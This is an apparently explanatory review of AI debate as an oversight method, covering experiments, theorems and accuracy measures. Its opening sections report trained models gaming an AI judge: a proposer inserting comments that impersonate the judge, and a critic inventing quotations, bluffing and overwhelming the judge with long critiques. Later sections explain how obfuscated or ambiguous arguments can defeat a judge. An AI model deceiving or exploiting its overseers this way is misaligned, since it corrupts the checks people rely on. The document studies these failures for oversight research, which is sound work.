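Without a critic, the proposer learned to deceive the judge. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the proposer didn't develop these tricks, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem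 flawed.

### The critic learns to exploit the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. The proposer initially solved nearly two-thirds of the problems, so the critic must have been persuading the judge to reject many correct solutions. Accuracy then collapsed, according to a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

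The researchers solved this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All the debate results above depend on that limit. The researchers warn that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless something restricts the players. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* likewise calls preventing such exploitation an open challenge. The August paper also mentions a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which proposers became more accurate while critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

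With the limit in place, the critic used two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and used bold text and emphatic language.

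The researchers instructed the critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but the reward favoured something else. Later, the critic rarely conceded and behaved just like one told to make the strongest case against every solution.

With the deliberately weakened judge mentioned earlier, the critic behaved worse and mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply made the judge focus more on the mathematics, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

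The blog post compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. The critic is allowed to lie because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer. By that standard, a false critique does no harm if the proposer still learns to solve problems correctly, but it can do harm if it makes the judge reject a correct solution. A word limit that stops the critic from bluffing at length also stops it from explaining a subtle error.

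### Finding fault is easier to learn than winning a judge over

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early, so the researchers tested whether the critic could have done better. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. One version learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. Another was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to support right solutions and refute wrong ones. It improved only slowly.

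Knowing the truth was therefore not enough to convince the judge of it. The researchers conclude that convincing a judge of the true solution is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from, but did not analyse the transcripts. The slow version also combined supporting right solutions with refuting wrong ones, so its results don't show which was harder.

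If the pattern holds more widely, training favours whichever side is attacking. This helps the judge reach the right verdict when the solution is wrong. But as the proposer improves, more of its solutions are right. At 75% accuracy, the critic is attacking a correct solution three times out of four, so it mostly practises arguing for the wrong verdict.

Methods of persuading the judge also carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, a proposer rewarded according to the answer key did much better on those problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for a proposer rewarded by the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A model can therefore learn to exploit a judge from relatively few examples.

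### What happened to the arguments for wrong answers

In all of these experiments, the most visible improvements in arguments for wrong answers had little to do with the question. Stock phrases, bold text and invented quotations could support almost any answer. They still count towards strategic quality, since the most convincing case for a wrong answer may be the one that best exploits the judge. But they are little guide to how much real evidence a clever debater could find for that answer.

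In one test, the researchers told the proposer to give an incorrect final answer. At first it did so clumsily, once writing that it "was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as that of a proposer with normal instructions, with or without a critic. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

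The proposer stopped arguing for wrong answers. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, since models should give up wrong answers when they can, but it makes the result less useful for finding out how strong an argument for a wrong answer can be. The researchers also describe their test as mild. An instruction in a prompt is easy to unlearn, and a model with a settled tendency to deceive might behave differently.

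Arnesen and colleagues forced their model to keep defending wrong answers, and the honest side gained slightly more. But their model was small and had only two rounds of training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried a more complicated form of debate on the same reading test with similarly small models. Those models barely learned. A modern model with much more training might find stronger arguments on either side.

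The critic in the August experiment comes closest to being a capable model trained at length to defend wrong verdicts. Its complaints about correct solutions rarely won a majority when it was limited to 150 words, but it won nearly every debate when it had no word limit. How persuasive trained arguments for wrong answers are depends on the length allowed and on who is judging.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

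The judge in the August experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. A wrong solution usually contains a step that fails, which a critic can name in 100 words, and the judge could often check the critic's claim by doing the calculation. The researchers warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one on subjective questions, where there are no such facts to check against.

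The word limit could also put the honest debater at a disadvantage on a question of interpretation. The honest debater may need the many small pieces of evidence that Beth Barnes described, and a limit of 100 words would cut most of them, while a debater with a false but simple reading might need only one quotation. Removing the limit would give the honest debater enough room but would also bring back the long critiques that overwhelmed the judge.

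Mathematics was harder to judge than other subjects in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. Finding an error was therefore not enough, and the judge might have to work out the answer itself. A judge asked only whether an essay's argument is sound would not have this problem.

The biggest obstacle may be noticing when training goes wrong. The researchers knew their judge was being fooled because they could compare its verdicts with an answer key. For tasks without one, the blog post suggests training smaller debaters against a smaller judge and measuring progress with a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth. This would reveal tricks that work only on the smaller judge, but not arguments for a wrong answer that also persuade the more powerful model.

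## Looking for a stronger case for the wrong answer

Researchers have so far rated the arguments, looked for unused evidence and trained the debaters, but none of these experiments could establish that the dishonest side had made its strongest possible case. Establishing that no better argument exists would require either checking every possible argument, which is practical only if there are few of them, or proving a limit on what any argument could achieve.

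### Trying every sentence in a passage

If an argument must be a single sentence copied from a text, every possible argument can be listed. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) built models to search such a list. They trained a judge model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then gave each answer option, right or wrong, its own "evidence agent". Each agent searched for the sentence that would most raise the judge's probability for the agent's answer if the judge was given that sentence instead of the passage.

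Some agents tested every sentence in the passage on the judge and kept the best one. This always finds the single sentence that is strongest for that judge. When an agent has to choose several sentences, there are too many combinations to test, so it adds the best next sentence each time and may miss a better set. Other agents learned to predict how the judge would react, without testing sentences on it.

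The questions came from two collections of English exams for Chinese students, RACE (written passages, four options) and DREAM (dialogues, three options). Teachers had deliberately made the wrong options plausible. The researchers then tested the chosen sentences on people, who saw the question, the options and one sentence, but not the passage. They used 100 questions from each collection and collected five responses for every answer option. The table shows how often people picked the option that the sentence was meant to support.

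| How the sentence was chosen | RACE, correct option | RACE, wrong option | DREAM, correct option | DREAM, wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| By people | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
| By an agent that predicts the judge | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |
| By an agent that tries every sentence on the strongest judge | 71.0% | 29.9% | 79.4% | 38.7% |

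For wrong answers, agents did about as well as people on RACE and slightly better on DREAM. So people looking for a sentence to support a wrong answer rarely missed a far more convincing one that the agents could find.

Perez and colleagues point out that on RACE the best agent succeeded more than twice as often for correct options as for wrong ones. Much of that gap existed before the agent had any influence, because people picked the correct option more than half of the time without seeing any sentence. The agent's sentence multiplied the odds of people picking its option by about 2.7 when the option was correct and 2.4 when it was wrong. So on RACE, one well-chosen sentence helped a wrong answer almost as much as a right one. On DREAM, the same agent multiplied the odds by about 4.5 for correct options and only 1.4 for wrong ones. The sentences that people chose show the same contrast,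 which suggests that DREAM's dialogues contained less support for wrong answers.

Trying every sentence on a judge model finds the strongest case for that model, which may not be the strongest case for people. On RACE, agents that searched this way convinced people of wrong options 28.4% of the time, compared with 31.1% for agents that had learned to predict the same judge. The researchers suspect that the full search sometimes picks a sentence that exploits a quirk of the judge model and means little to a person.

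*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) applies a similar method to longer text. It pairs paragraphs that support "yes" to a controversial question with paragraphs that support "no", shows each pair to a model in both orders, and scores each paragraph by how often the model chooses the answer it supports. This ranks the paragraphs that a search returned, but a debater could always write a more convincing one. Nobody can try every argument a debater might write, so looking for strong arguments for a wrong answer shows only that it can be made at least as convincing as the best one found.

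### What a text offers a wrong answer

How strong a case can be made for a wrong answer depends on the text and the question. In early tests on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase copied from the passage, Perez and colleagues found that agents could convince the judge only when they supported the correct answer. Some questions in tests of this kind, such as a "when" question about a passage with only one date, have only one plausible answer.

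The easiest material to find is a sentence that means something else in context, like "The end of the line" in the alien-ship story. A story is short enough for a patient debater or a program to check every sentence. An opponent who knows the text can usually answer by quoting the next line, if there is another turn.

Facts that the author leaves out are harder to search for. Smith's story never mentions bounty hunters, so it contains no line denying that the ship's masters are bounty hunters. A dishonest debater can propose any motive that the story doesn't rule out, and there is no complete list of those. The honest debater can reply that nothing in the story supports the idea, but this reply is weaker when the correct answer also has to be inferred.

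When a question is interpretive, a debater can choose which of a long story's many details matter. The best case for the wrong answer may then be a sincere reading, and finding a stronger case may show only that the question was poor. This makes stories poorly suited to testing how persuasive a lie can be. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues tried debates about texts first, then settled on physics puzzles, partly because judges would be unfamiliar with the concepts.

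### Trying to break debate with physics puzzles

*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI looked for dishonest strategies that beat debate, starting in late 2019. They ran debates, and when the dishonest side got away with something, they changed the rules to prevent it and tried again. If the debates started to work, they planned to choose harder questions, bring in outsiders to attack the method and offer bounties. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. People who change the rules each time a dishonest argument succeeds are more likely to find strong dishonest arguments than writers paid a few cents per vote.

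The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same. The team wanted questions with one clearly right answer. When someone tried to write the dishonest case, several promising questions turned out to be vague enough to make a different answer reasonable.

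At first the debaters wrote freely, and the dishonest one won by evading questions. When the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice varied in density, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate were not reliable. The team then required debaters to break their arguments into short claims and to continue with one disputed claim at a time, so that the judge would eventually decide a small, specific question.

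Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which displaces more water once the air has gone, or the ice and air together, which don't. Each step of the argument was defensible on some reading, but no reading made both steps true. If the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, the dishonest one could say the claim was about the ice alone. If the honest debater denied that the water would spill over, the dishonest one could switch back to the ice and air together.

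Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. The honest debater may question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment it made the claim. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it must commit to one meaning or risk contradicting itself. Saving a copy is straightforward with an AI model. For human debaters, the team proposed questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

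### Errors that neither debater can locate

The team could not stop the next dishonest strategy. In a debate about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes, Barnes played both sides. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had a higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but when she argued for the honest side she couldn't say where the mistake was.

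In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described the general problem of obfuscated arguments. Such an argument is long, and only a few of its steps are wrong. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

A dishonest debater doesn't need to know much to build such an argument. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that starts with a false answer, F, and a related claim, A, that is about as likely to be true as false. The debater asserts two things:

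1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these statements is wrong. The first is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so neither knows which statement to attack. The dishonest debater then defends each statement in the same way, using another uncertain claim. There are four statements after two rounds of splitting and 1,024 after ten, but only one is false in each case.

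The judge checks only the debate's final statement. An honest debater who has to guess at every split will reach the false statement in one debate out of 1,024. In the other 1,023, the judge will find that the dishonest debater's final statement is true.

Having proof of the right answer doesn't help the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick some number X and say that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number.

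Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work. The honest debater could explain that a proof about the quick test is far easier to check than a search for factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence. They found no equivalent explanation in physics. As far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments that looked much like honest ones for every physics question they were studying.

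Honest arguments were long too. In two examples, the honest case already contained about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. Where the debaters finally disagreed, their confidence in a claim differed very little, at most between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of something, which Barnes and Christiano considered too much to ask.

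*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the honest case can be so long. An AI system may reach its answer in a few of its own steps, but the same reasoning may be too long to write out in steps that a person can judge.

### Why the honest debater has no good reply

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can truthfully say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Long correct arguments will therefore lose if the judge accepts this objection, and obfuscated arguments will win if the judge rejects it.

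One reader suggested that the debaters argue about whether the argument is of this deceptive kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems and sensing that one approach will get messy. That may be a good reason for the expert to distrust an argument, but it is hard to justify to a judge who lacks that experience. Barnes later described a similar difficulty with stories, where an honest debater may have a correct impression but be unable to explain it.

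The evidence for obfuscated arguments in practice is suggestive but limited. Barnes and Christiano showed that people can build such arguments for ordinary physics puzzles, printing examples for three problems, but they didn't report how often judges were fooled by them. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The strategy was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater can rely on evasion and ambiguity instead.

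Later experiments probably couldn't have revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments. A writer with 500 characters, or a critic with 100 words, has no room for an argument with dozens of steps. On questions about stories, the honest debater can usually find the passage that proves a claim false by searching the full text. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, has written that later experiments were "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". The absence of obfuscated arguments from the reading-comprehension debates is therefore little reassurance about harder questions. Irving hopes for more experiments with people and for datasets built to provoke such arguments.

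### A debate simple enough to solve

In a simple enough debate, one can calculate the strongest case for each side. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes a model called feature debate, in which the world is a list of facts and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Both debaters know all the facts, while the judge knows only how likely each one is. The debaters take turns revealing one fact at a time. The model leaves out lies, on the grounds that an opponent could point them out and the judge could check and punish them.

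When the turns run out, the judge calculates how likely the answer is, given the revealed facts. The judge doesn't allow for the debaters having chosen what to reveal. Each debater's score depends on how close the judge's final belief is to each answer:

score = distance from the belief to the opponent's answer − distance from the belief to the debater's own answer

Suppose the question is whether three switches are all on. They are, but the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off, so the judge initially believes there is a 12.5% chance that all three are on. The honest debater answers yes, which counts as 1, and the dishonest debater answers no, which counts as 0. On each turn the honest debater reveals that one switch is on, and the dishonest debater reveals something irrelevant.

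| Turns for each debater | Judge's final belief that all three are on | Honest debater's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −0.5 | Dishonest debater |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | Tie |
| 3 | 100% | 1 | Honest debater |

The honest debater wins with three turns, whatever the dishonest debater does, but loses with one turn, even though the dishonest debater has said nothing in favour of the wrong answer. No fact about the switches would help the dishonest debater, so the best it can do is change the subject. Anyone rating the two arguments would prefer the honest one, but the judge would still end up closer to the wrong answer.

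Kovařík and Carey prove that if the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, the best strategies lead to the truth, because a debater can reveal everything relevant. If it depends on even one more fact, the judge's error can be as large as possible in the worst case, since a debater may need help from an opponent who has no reason to give it.

Debates on other questions fail in different ways. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches is on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge stays at 50% until the last one is revealed. If the judge expects most switches to be off, each one revealed to be on swings the judge from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other, and the last speaker wins. A dishonest debater may also be able to stall by revealing a fact that seems to refute the honest side. The honest debater then has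 to use one or more turns to reveal facts that explain it away.

These cases suggest a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably not leading to the truth. In the model, the error is always at least half of a gap that measures how much the order can matter. A small effect is less informative, since the three-switch debate with one turn goes wrong in either order.

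### When it is possible to know that nothing better is left

Kovařík and Carey also consider questions where each fact is a separate piece of evidence, like independent reviews of a car. They measure belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. On this scale, each piece of independent evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so the best case for an answer consists of the strongest pieces of evidence for it, one for each of the debater's turns.

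If both debaters start with their strongest evidence, the judge can work out how far the remaining evidence could move them. Suppose the judge is 90% sure of one answer, which is 2.2 in natural log-odds. The other debater's latest piece of evidence moved the judge by 0.4, and that debater has three turns left. Later evidence will be no stronger, so the three turns can move the judge by at most 1.2. That would leave the judge at 1.0, or about 73% sure of the same answer, so the debate could end before those turns without changing who wins.

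This comes about as close as any of this work to showing that a debater has no better argument left. It works because the evidence is independent, the debaters know all of it and the judge weighs each piece correctly. Quotations from a story rarely meet these conditions, since two may make the same point or one may change the meaning of another. The model also rules out obfuscated arguments, because a debater who knows every fact can always find the false step.

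### Prover-estimator debate

A different response is to change the rules so that the honest side can win without locating the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. A prover answers a yes-or-no question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. An estimator only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

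1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward that is more likely the closer this probability is to its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and lists a few subclaims that would settle the claim.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
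4. If these probabilities imply a different figure for the current claim from the one the estimator gave before, the prover gains when the difference is in the direction it named and loses when it is in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that as the current claim.
6. When the debate reaches a claim simple enough for a person, human judgement settles it. The prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator's probability was, and in which direction.

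The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise each round, so a prover who exposes the estimator late in the debate more than makes up for earlier losses.

The important change is in step 5, which requires the prover to pick a step where the estimator is wrong. In the earlier designs, the honest debater had to pick the faulty step in an obfuscated argument.

Suppose a dishonest prover lists ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can treat each subclaim as equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90% probability and the argument as a whole a probability of zero. If the prover picks a subclaim and claims that 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can therefore reject the argument without finding the error.

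### What the argument has to withstand

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true, the estimator can insist that one is false and give each a 90% probability of being true. It is then only slightly wrong about each subclaim but completely wrong about the conclusion, and the prover can earn little by pointing to any one subclaim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to small doubts about its parts. They measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. In the argument with ten necessary steps, a 10% chance of error in each step can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong, so ρ is 10.

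Their example of a more stable argument is about whether most studies find that a drug works. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that it does. To remove the majority, a critic has to discredit ten of the 40. If any ten are equally likely to be the bad ones, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being among them. Overturning the conclusion for certain therefore requires a 25% doubt about every favourable study, so ρ is 4. The many small clues that Barnes saw as typical of questions about stories might also form a stable argument, because losing one or two would change little.

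### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover that has a stable argument and knows the true answer to every subclaim can secure a positive average payoff on nearly all questions, however strong the estimator is. They also prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average payoff using not much more computation than the prover uses. That limit depends on how often the prover's initial answers are correct.

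The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't require stability. The estimator can defeat an unstable argument whether it is true or false, so the protocol avoids accepting obfuscated arguments but also rejects some correct ones. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since one wrong step can ruin a proof, and the researchers suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument instead.

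The way the 2025 version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

Stability also affects how many debates are needed for a useful training signal. The number grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds, so with five rounds it is on the order of 1,000 if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10. The estimator's computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. One factor in the bound is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so a practical version could use only a few per round.

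A more serious limitation is that the proof only shows a suitable estimator exists. The researchers construct it by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Training would have to produce a good estimator without those answers. The guarantee also covers only average payoffs across many questions, so a dishonest prover could still win on individual ones.

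If training works, it would indirectly show whether a stronger case for the wrong answer remains to be found. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers could tell from the prover's average payoff whether training had succeeded, because a prover without stable arguments that it understands should average below a known threshold. But a weak estimator could also let a dishonest prover earn a high payoff, so developers would first need to know that the estimator was good enough. The researchers leave experiments with language models to future work.

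### The disagreement in August 2026

Researchers disagree about whether methods like this can be made to work for AI systems far more capable than people. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published *Transcript*, a record of a 90-minute debate on this question between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky writes about AI risk and has long argued that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic. He began by saying that he expected aligning superhuman AI to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

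That dispute is much broader than whether an estimator can beat an obfuscated argument, and the theorem can't resolve it. The theorem assumes the human verdict in the last round is correct. Irving and his co-authors list systematic errors in human judgement as an unsolved problem, along with the possibility that debaters will hide information in the subclaims. A dishonest prover that found a claim people reliably get wrong could win by ending the debate there, without obfuscating anything.

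## What a gap in quality implies about judge accuracy

Researchers can't list every argument a debater might make for a wrong answer, but they can compare the arguments that debaters did make. In 2022 and 2024, they found that the arguments for correct answers were better. How much this implies about judge accuracy depends on how they measured quality.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Who rates | What the rater knows | What a high score means | Needs the correct answer? |
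|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10, used by Parrish and colleagues | Researchers | The whole story and, in practice, the right answer | The rater can't think of a better argument for that side | Only to compare the two sides |
| Use of evidence out of 5, used by Michael and colleagues | Debaters | The whole story, the official answer and who won | The debater used the available evidence as well as possible | Only to compare the two sides |
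| Pass mark on a debate rubric, used by Liu and colleagues | A model | The debate | The side meets a standard borrowed from school debating | No |
| Choice between two arguments, used by Carro and colleagues | A model | Both arguments, but not the writer's own view | The argument is clearer, more relevant or better supported | No |
| Win rate and overall Elo rating, used by Khan and colleagues | The judge | Only what the debaters reveal | The judge often picks this debater's answer | No |
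| Correct-side advantage, also used by Khan and colleagues | The judge | Only what the debaters reveal | The debater persuades more when its answer is correct | Yes |
| Judge accuracy | The judge, checked against an answer key | Varies between experiments | The judge usually picks the correct answer | Yes |

Developers can use the measures that need no answer key on questions nobody can yet answer, but those measures can't show whether the judge is being misled. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, the proposer trained without a critic misled the judge.

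### From persuasiveness to accuracy

When both debaters are copies of one model, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins. The Elo formula therefore turns a correct-side advantage directly into judge accuracy:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−advantage / 400))

| Correct-side advantage | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 300 points | 85% |

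These figures use the scale of Khan and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues divide the advantage by 500, so on their scale an advantage of 300 points gives 80%.

When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between the debater's ratings for defending correct and wrong answers. Suppose a debater is rated 150 when it defends correct answers and −50 when it defends wrong ones. The difference is 200 points, so the judge will be right 76% of the time. Then suppose training adds 300 points to both ratings. The trained debater is far more persuasive, and would beat the old version in 95% of debates when defending the correct answer and 64% when defending the wrong one. But the difference between its ratings is still 200 points, so a judge watching it debate a copy of itself will still be right 76% of the time.

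The debater that Arnesen and colleagues trained in 2024 beat its starting version 82.5% of the time but raised judge accuracy by only 4 points. Researchers therefore can't tell much about accuracy from a large gain in persuasiveness until they measure that gain separately for the correct and incorrect sides.

The conversion also goes wrong if someone averages advantages across different kinds of question. Suppose half the questions in a test are factual, with an advantage of 600 points, and half are interpretive, with no advantage. The average of 300 points suggests 85% accuracy, but the judge would be right on 97% of the factual questions and 50% of the interpretive ones, or about 73% overall. Beyond a certain point, extra advantage on easy questions adds almost nothing to accuracy, so it can't make up for questions on which the two sides are evenly matched.

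### Why strategic quality does not convert

Raters in Parrish and colleagues' study scored each argument out of 10 by comparing it with the best argument for the same answer, not with the opponent's argument. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, which is compatible with almost any level of judge accuracy.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each answer has a ceiling, which is the strength, in rating points, of the best possible argument for it, and that an argument scoring 7.5 reaches 75% of its answer's ceiling.

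| Invented ceilings, correct and wrong | Strength at scores of 7.5 and 7.2 | Judge accuracy | Accuracy if both sides scored 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 | 300 and 288 | 52% | 50% |
| 400 and 100 | 300 and 72 | 79% | 85% |
| 200 and 400 | 150 and 288 | 31% | 24% |

Raters would give the same pair of scores in all three rows. In the top row, the two cases are equally strong and argued about equally well, so the judge does no better than chance. In the middle row, the writer defending the wrong answer comes almost as close as the opponent to the best argument their side allows, but the case itself is weak, so the judge is usually right. In the bottom row, the text is misleading and supports the wrong answer better than the right one.

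The last column matters most for using debate with very capable systems. If both debaters argue perfectly, accuracy depends entirely on the ceilings, which the scores don't measure. High scores on both sides still suggest that the result won't change much as the debaters improve, provided the raters would have recognised a better argument.

Michael and colleagues came closer to collecting the needed data in 2023, when their feedback form included a separate question about the available evidence. Even with the averages, someone would still have to find out how much a given amount of evidence changes a judge's view.

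### Whether the 2022 gaps exceed rater noise

Before interpreting the 2022 gaps, we should check whether they could be due to chance. Parrish and colleagues don't give a margin of error, but they do report how far apart the two raters' scores were on average, which is enough for a rough estimate. The estimate is this reference's own.

It assumes that each rater's score equals the argument's true score plus a random error, that the errors follow a bell curve, and that they are independent of each other. It also assumes 48 questions, the middle of the possible range of 40 to 56. Under these assumptions:

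1. The typical error of one rater is the average difference between two raters divided by 1.13. A difference of 1.5 points implies an error of about 1.3.
2. Averaging two raters over 48 questions divides that error by the square root of 96, or about 9.8.
3. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its chance error, is the square root of the sum of the two sides' squared errors.

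| | Opening arguments | Counter-arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in favour of the correct side | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average rater difference, correct and wrong side | 1.5 and 1.3 | 1.3 and 1.8 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Gap divided by its standard error | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 95% range for the gap | −0.05 to 0.65 | 0.41 to 1.19 |

Rater noise could easily explain the gap in the opening arguments, but it almost certainly doesn't explain the gap in the counter-arguments. Both conclusions hold whether the calculation uses 40 or 56 questions. Rounding might change the conclusion about the opening arguments, because averages published as 7.5 and 7.2 could differ by almost 0.4. The 0.5-point increase in the gap between rounds could also be noise, since it is only about 1.9 times its standard error.

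This calculation covers only noise from the raters. The four stories are a small sample, and other stories might have given different averages. If the true quality of arguments varies from question to question by about 1.7 points or more, even the 0.8-point gap might not recur on a new set of questions. The calculation also can't detect a bias that all four raters shared, such as marking down misleading arguments because they knew the right answer.

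The writers probably did receive higher marks for counter-arguments on the correct side, for whatever reason. Yet judges who read the counter-arguments were no more accurate than judges who didn't. This can happen in at least three ways.

### The judge already had the information

An argument can be better than its opponent's without giving the judge new information. In the 2022 experiment, judges who had only the story and both sides' quotations answered correctly about 75% of the time under the lenient payment rule. When a writer pointed to the decisive passage, it was often already on the judge's screen.

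Kenton and colleagues provide a clearer case because they used the same judge to measure both the gap in argument quality and the benefit of debate. When Gemini 1.5 Pro could see everything the debaters saw, arguments for correct answers were much more persuasive than arguments for wrong ones. But the judge was less accurate after a debate than when it answered the question without one. In such a case, much of the correct side's advantage may come from what the judge already knows.

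A judge who is right 60% of the time without hearing any arguments already gives the correct side the equivalent of a 70-point rating lead. The table converts published accuracies from Khan and colleagues and from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* into rating points in the same way.

| Judge and task | Lead without arguments | Lead after debate | Change |
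|---|---|---|---|
| People, hidden stories | 70 | 346 | +276 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, hidden stories | −14 | 200 | +214 |
| People, scientific developments | −61 | 53 | +114 |
| GPT-5.2, scientific developments | 299 | 390 | +90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, scientific developments | 305 | 230 | −75 |

After reading debates, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the correct side by 230 points, far more than people did on the same subjects. But people were more accurate with debates than without them, while Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate, although its drop was not statistically significant. The size of a judge's lead for the correct side therefore does not show whether debate helped that judge. The top row is approximate, because people answered different questions with and without debates.

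### The judge could not perceive the gap

A difference in quality also doesn't help a judge who can't detect it. When Khan and colleagues matched their most heavily selected version of GPT-4-Turbo against a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the GPT-4-Turbo debater's win rate corresponded to a lead of about 260 points with GPT-4-Turbo judging, 190 with Claude 2.1 and 140 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. All three judges saw the same arguments, so the weakest judge responded to only about half as much of the difference as the best one did.

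The benefit can disappear if the judge is weak enough. Gemma 7B was the only judge that gained nothing from Kenton and colleagues' debates about hidden texts, and they think it was too weak to learn much from the arguments.

Elasky and colleagues found two pairings of models in which debate didn't help the judge, and these results are harder to interpret. The judges often failed to check the critic's claims, but the critic was also no better than the judge at classifying solutions, so there may have been little difference in quality to perceive. The researchers found that a more obvious measure, how much better a model is at checking solutions than at producing them, didn't predict where debate would help.

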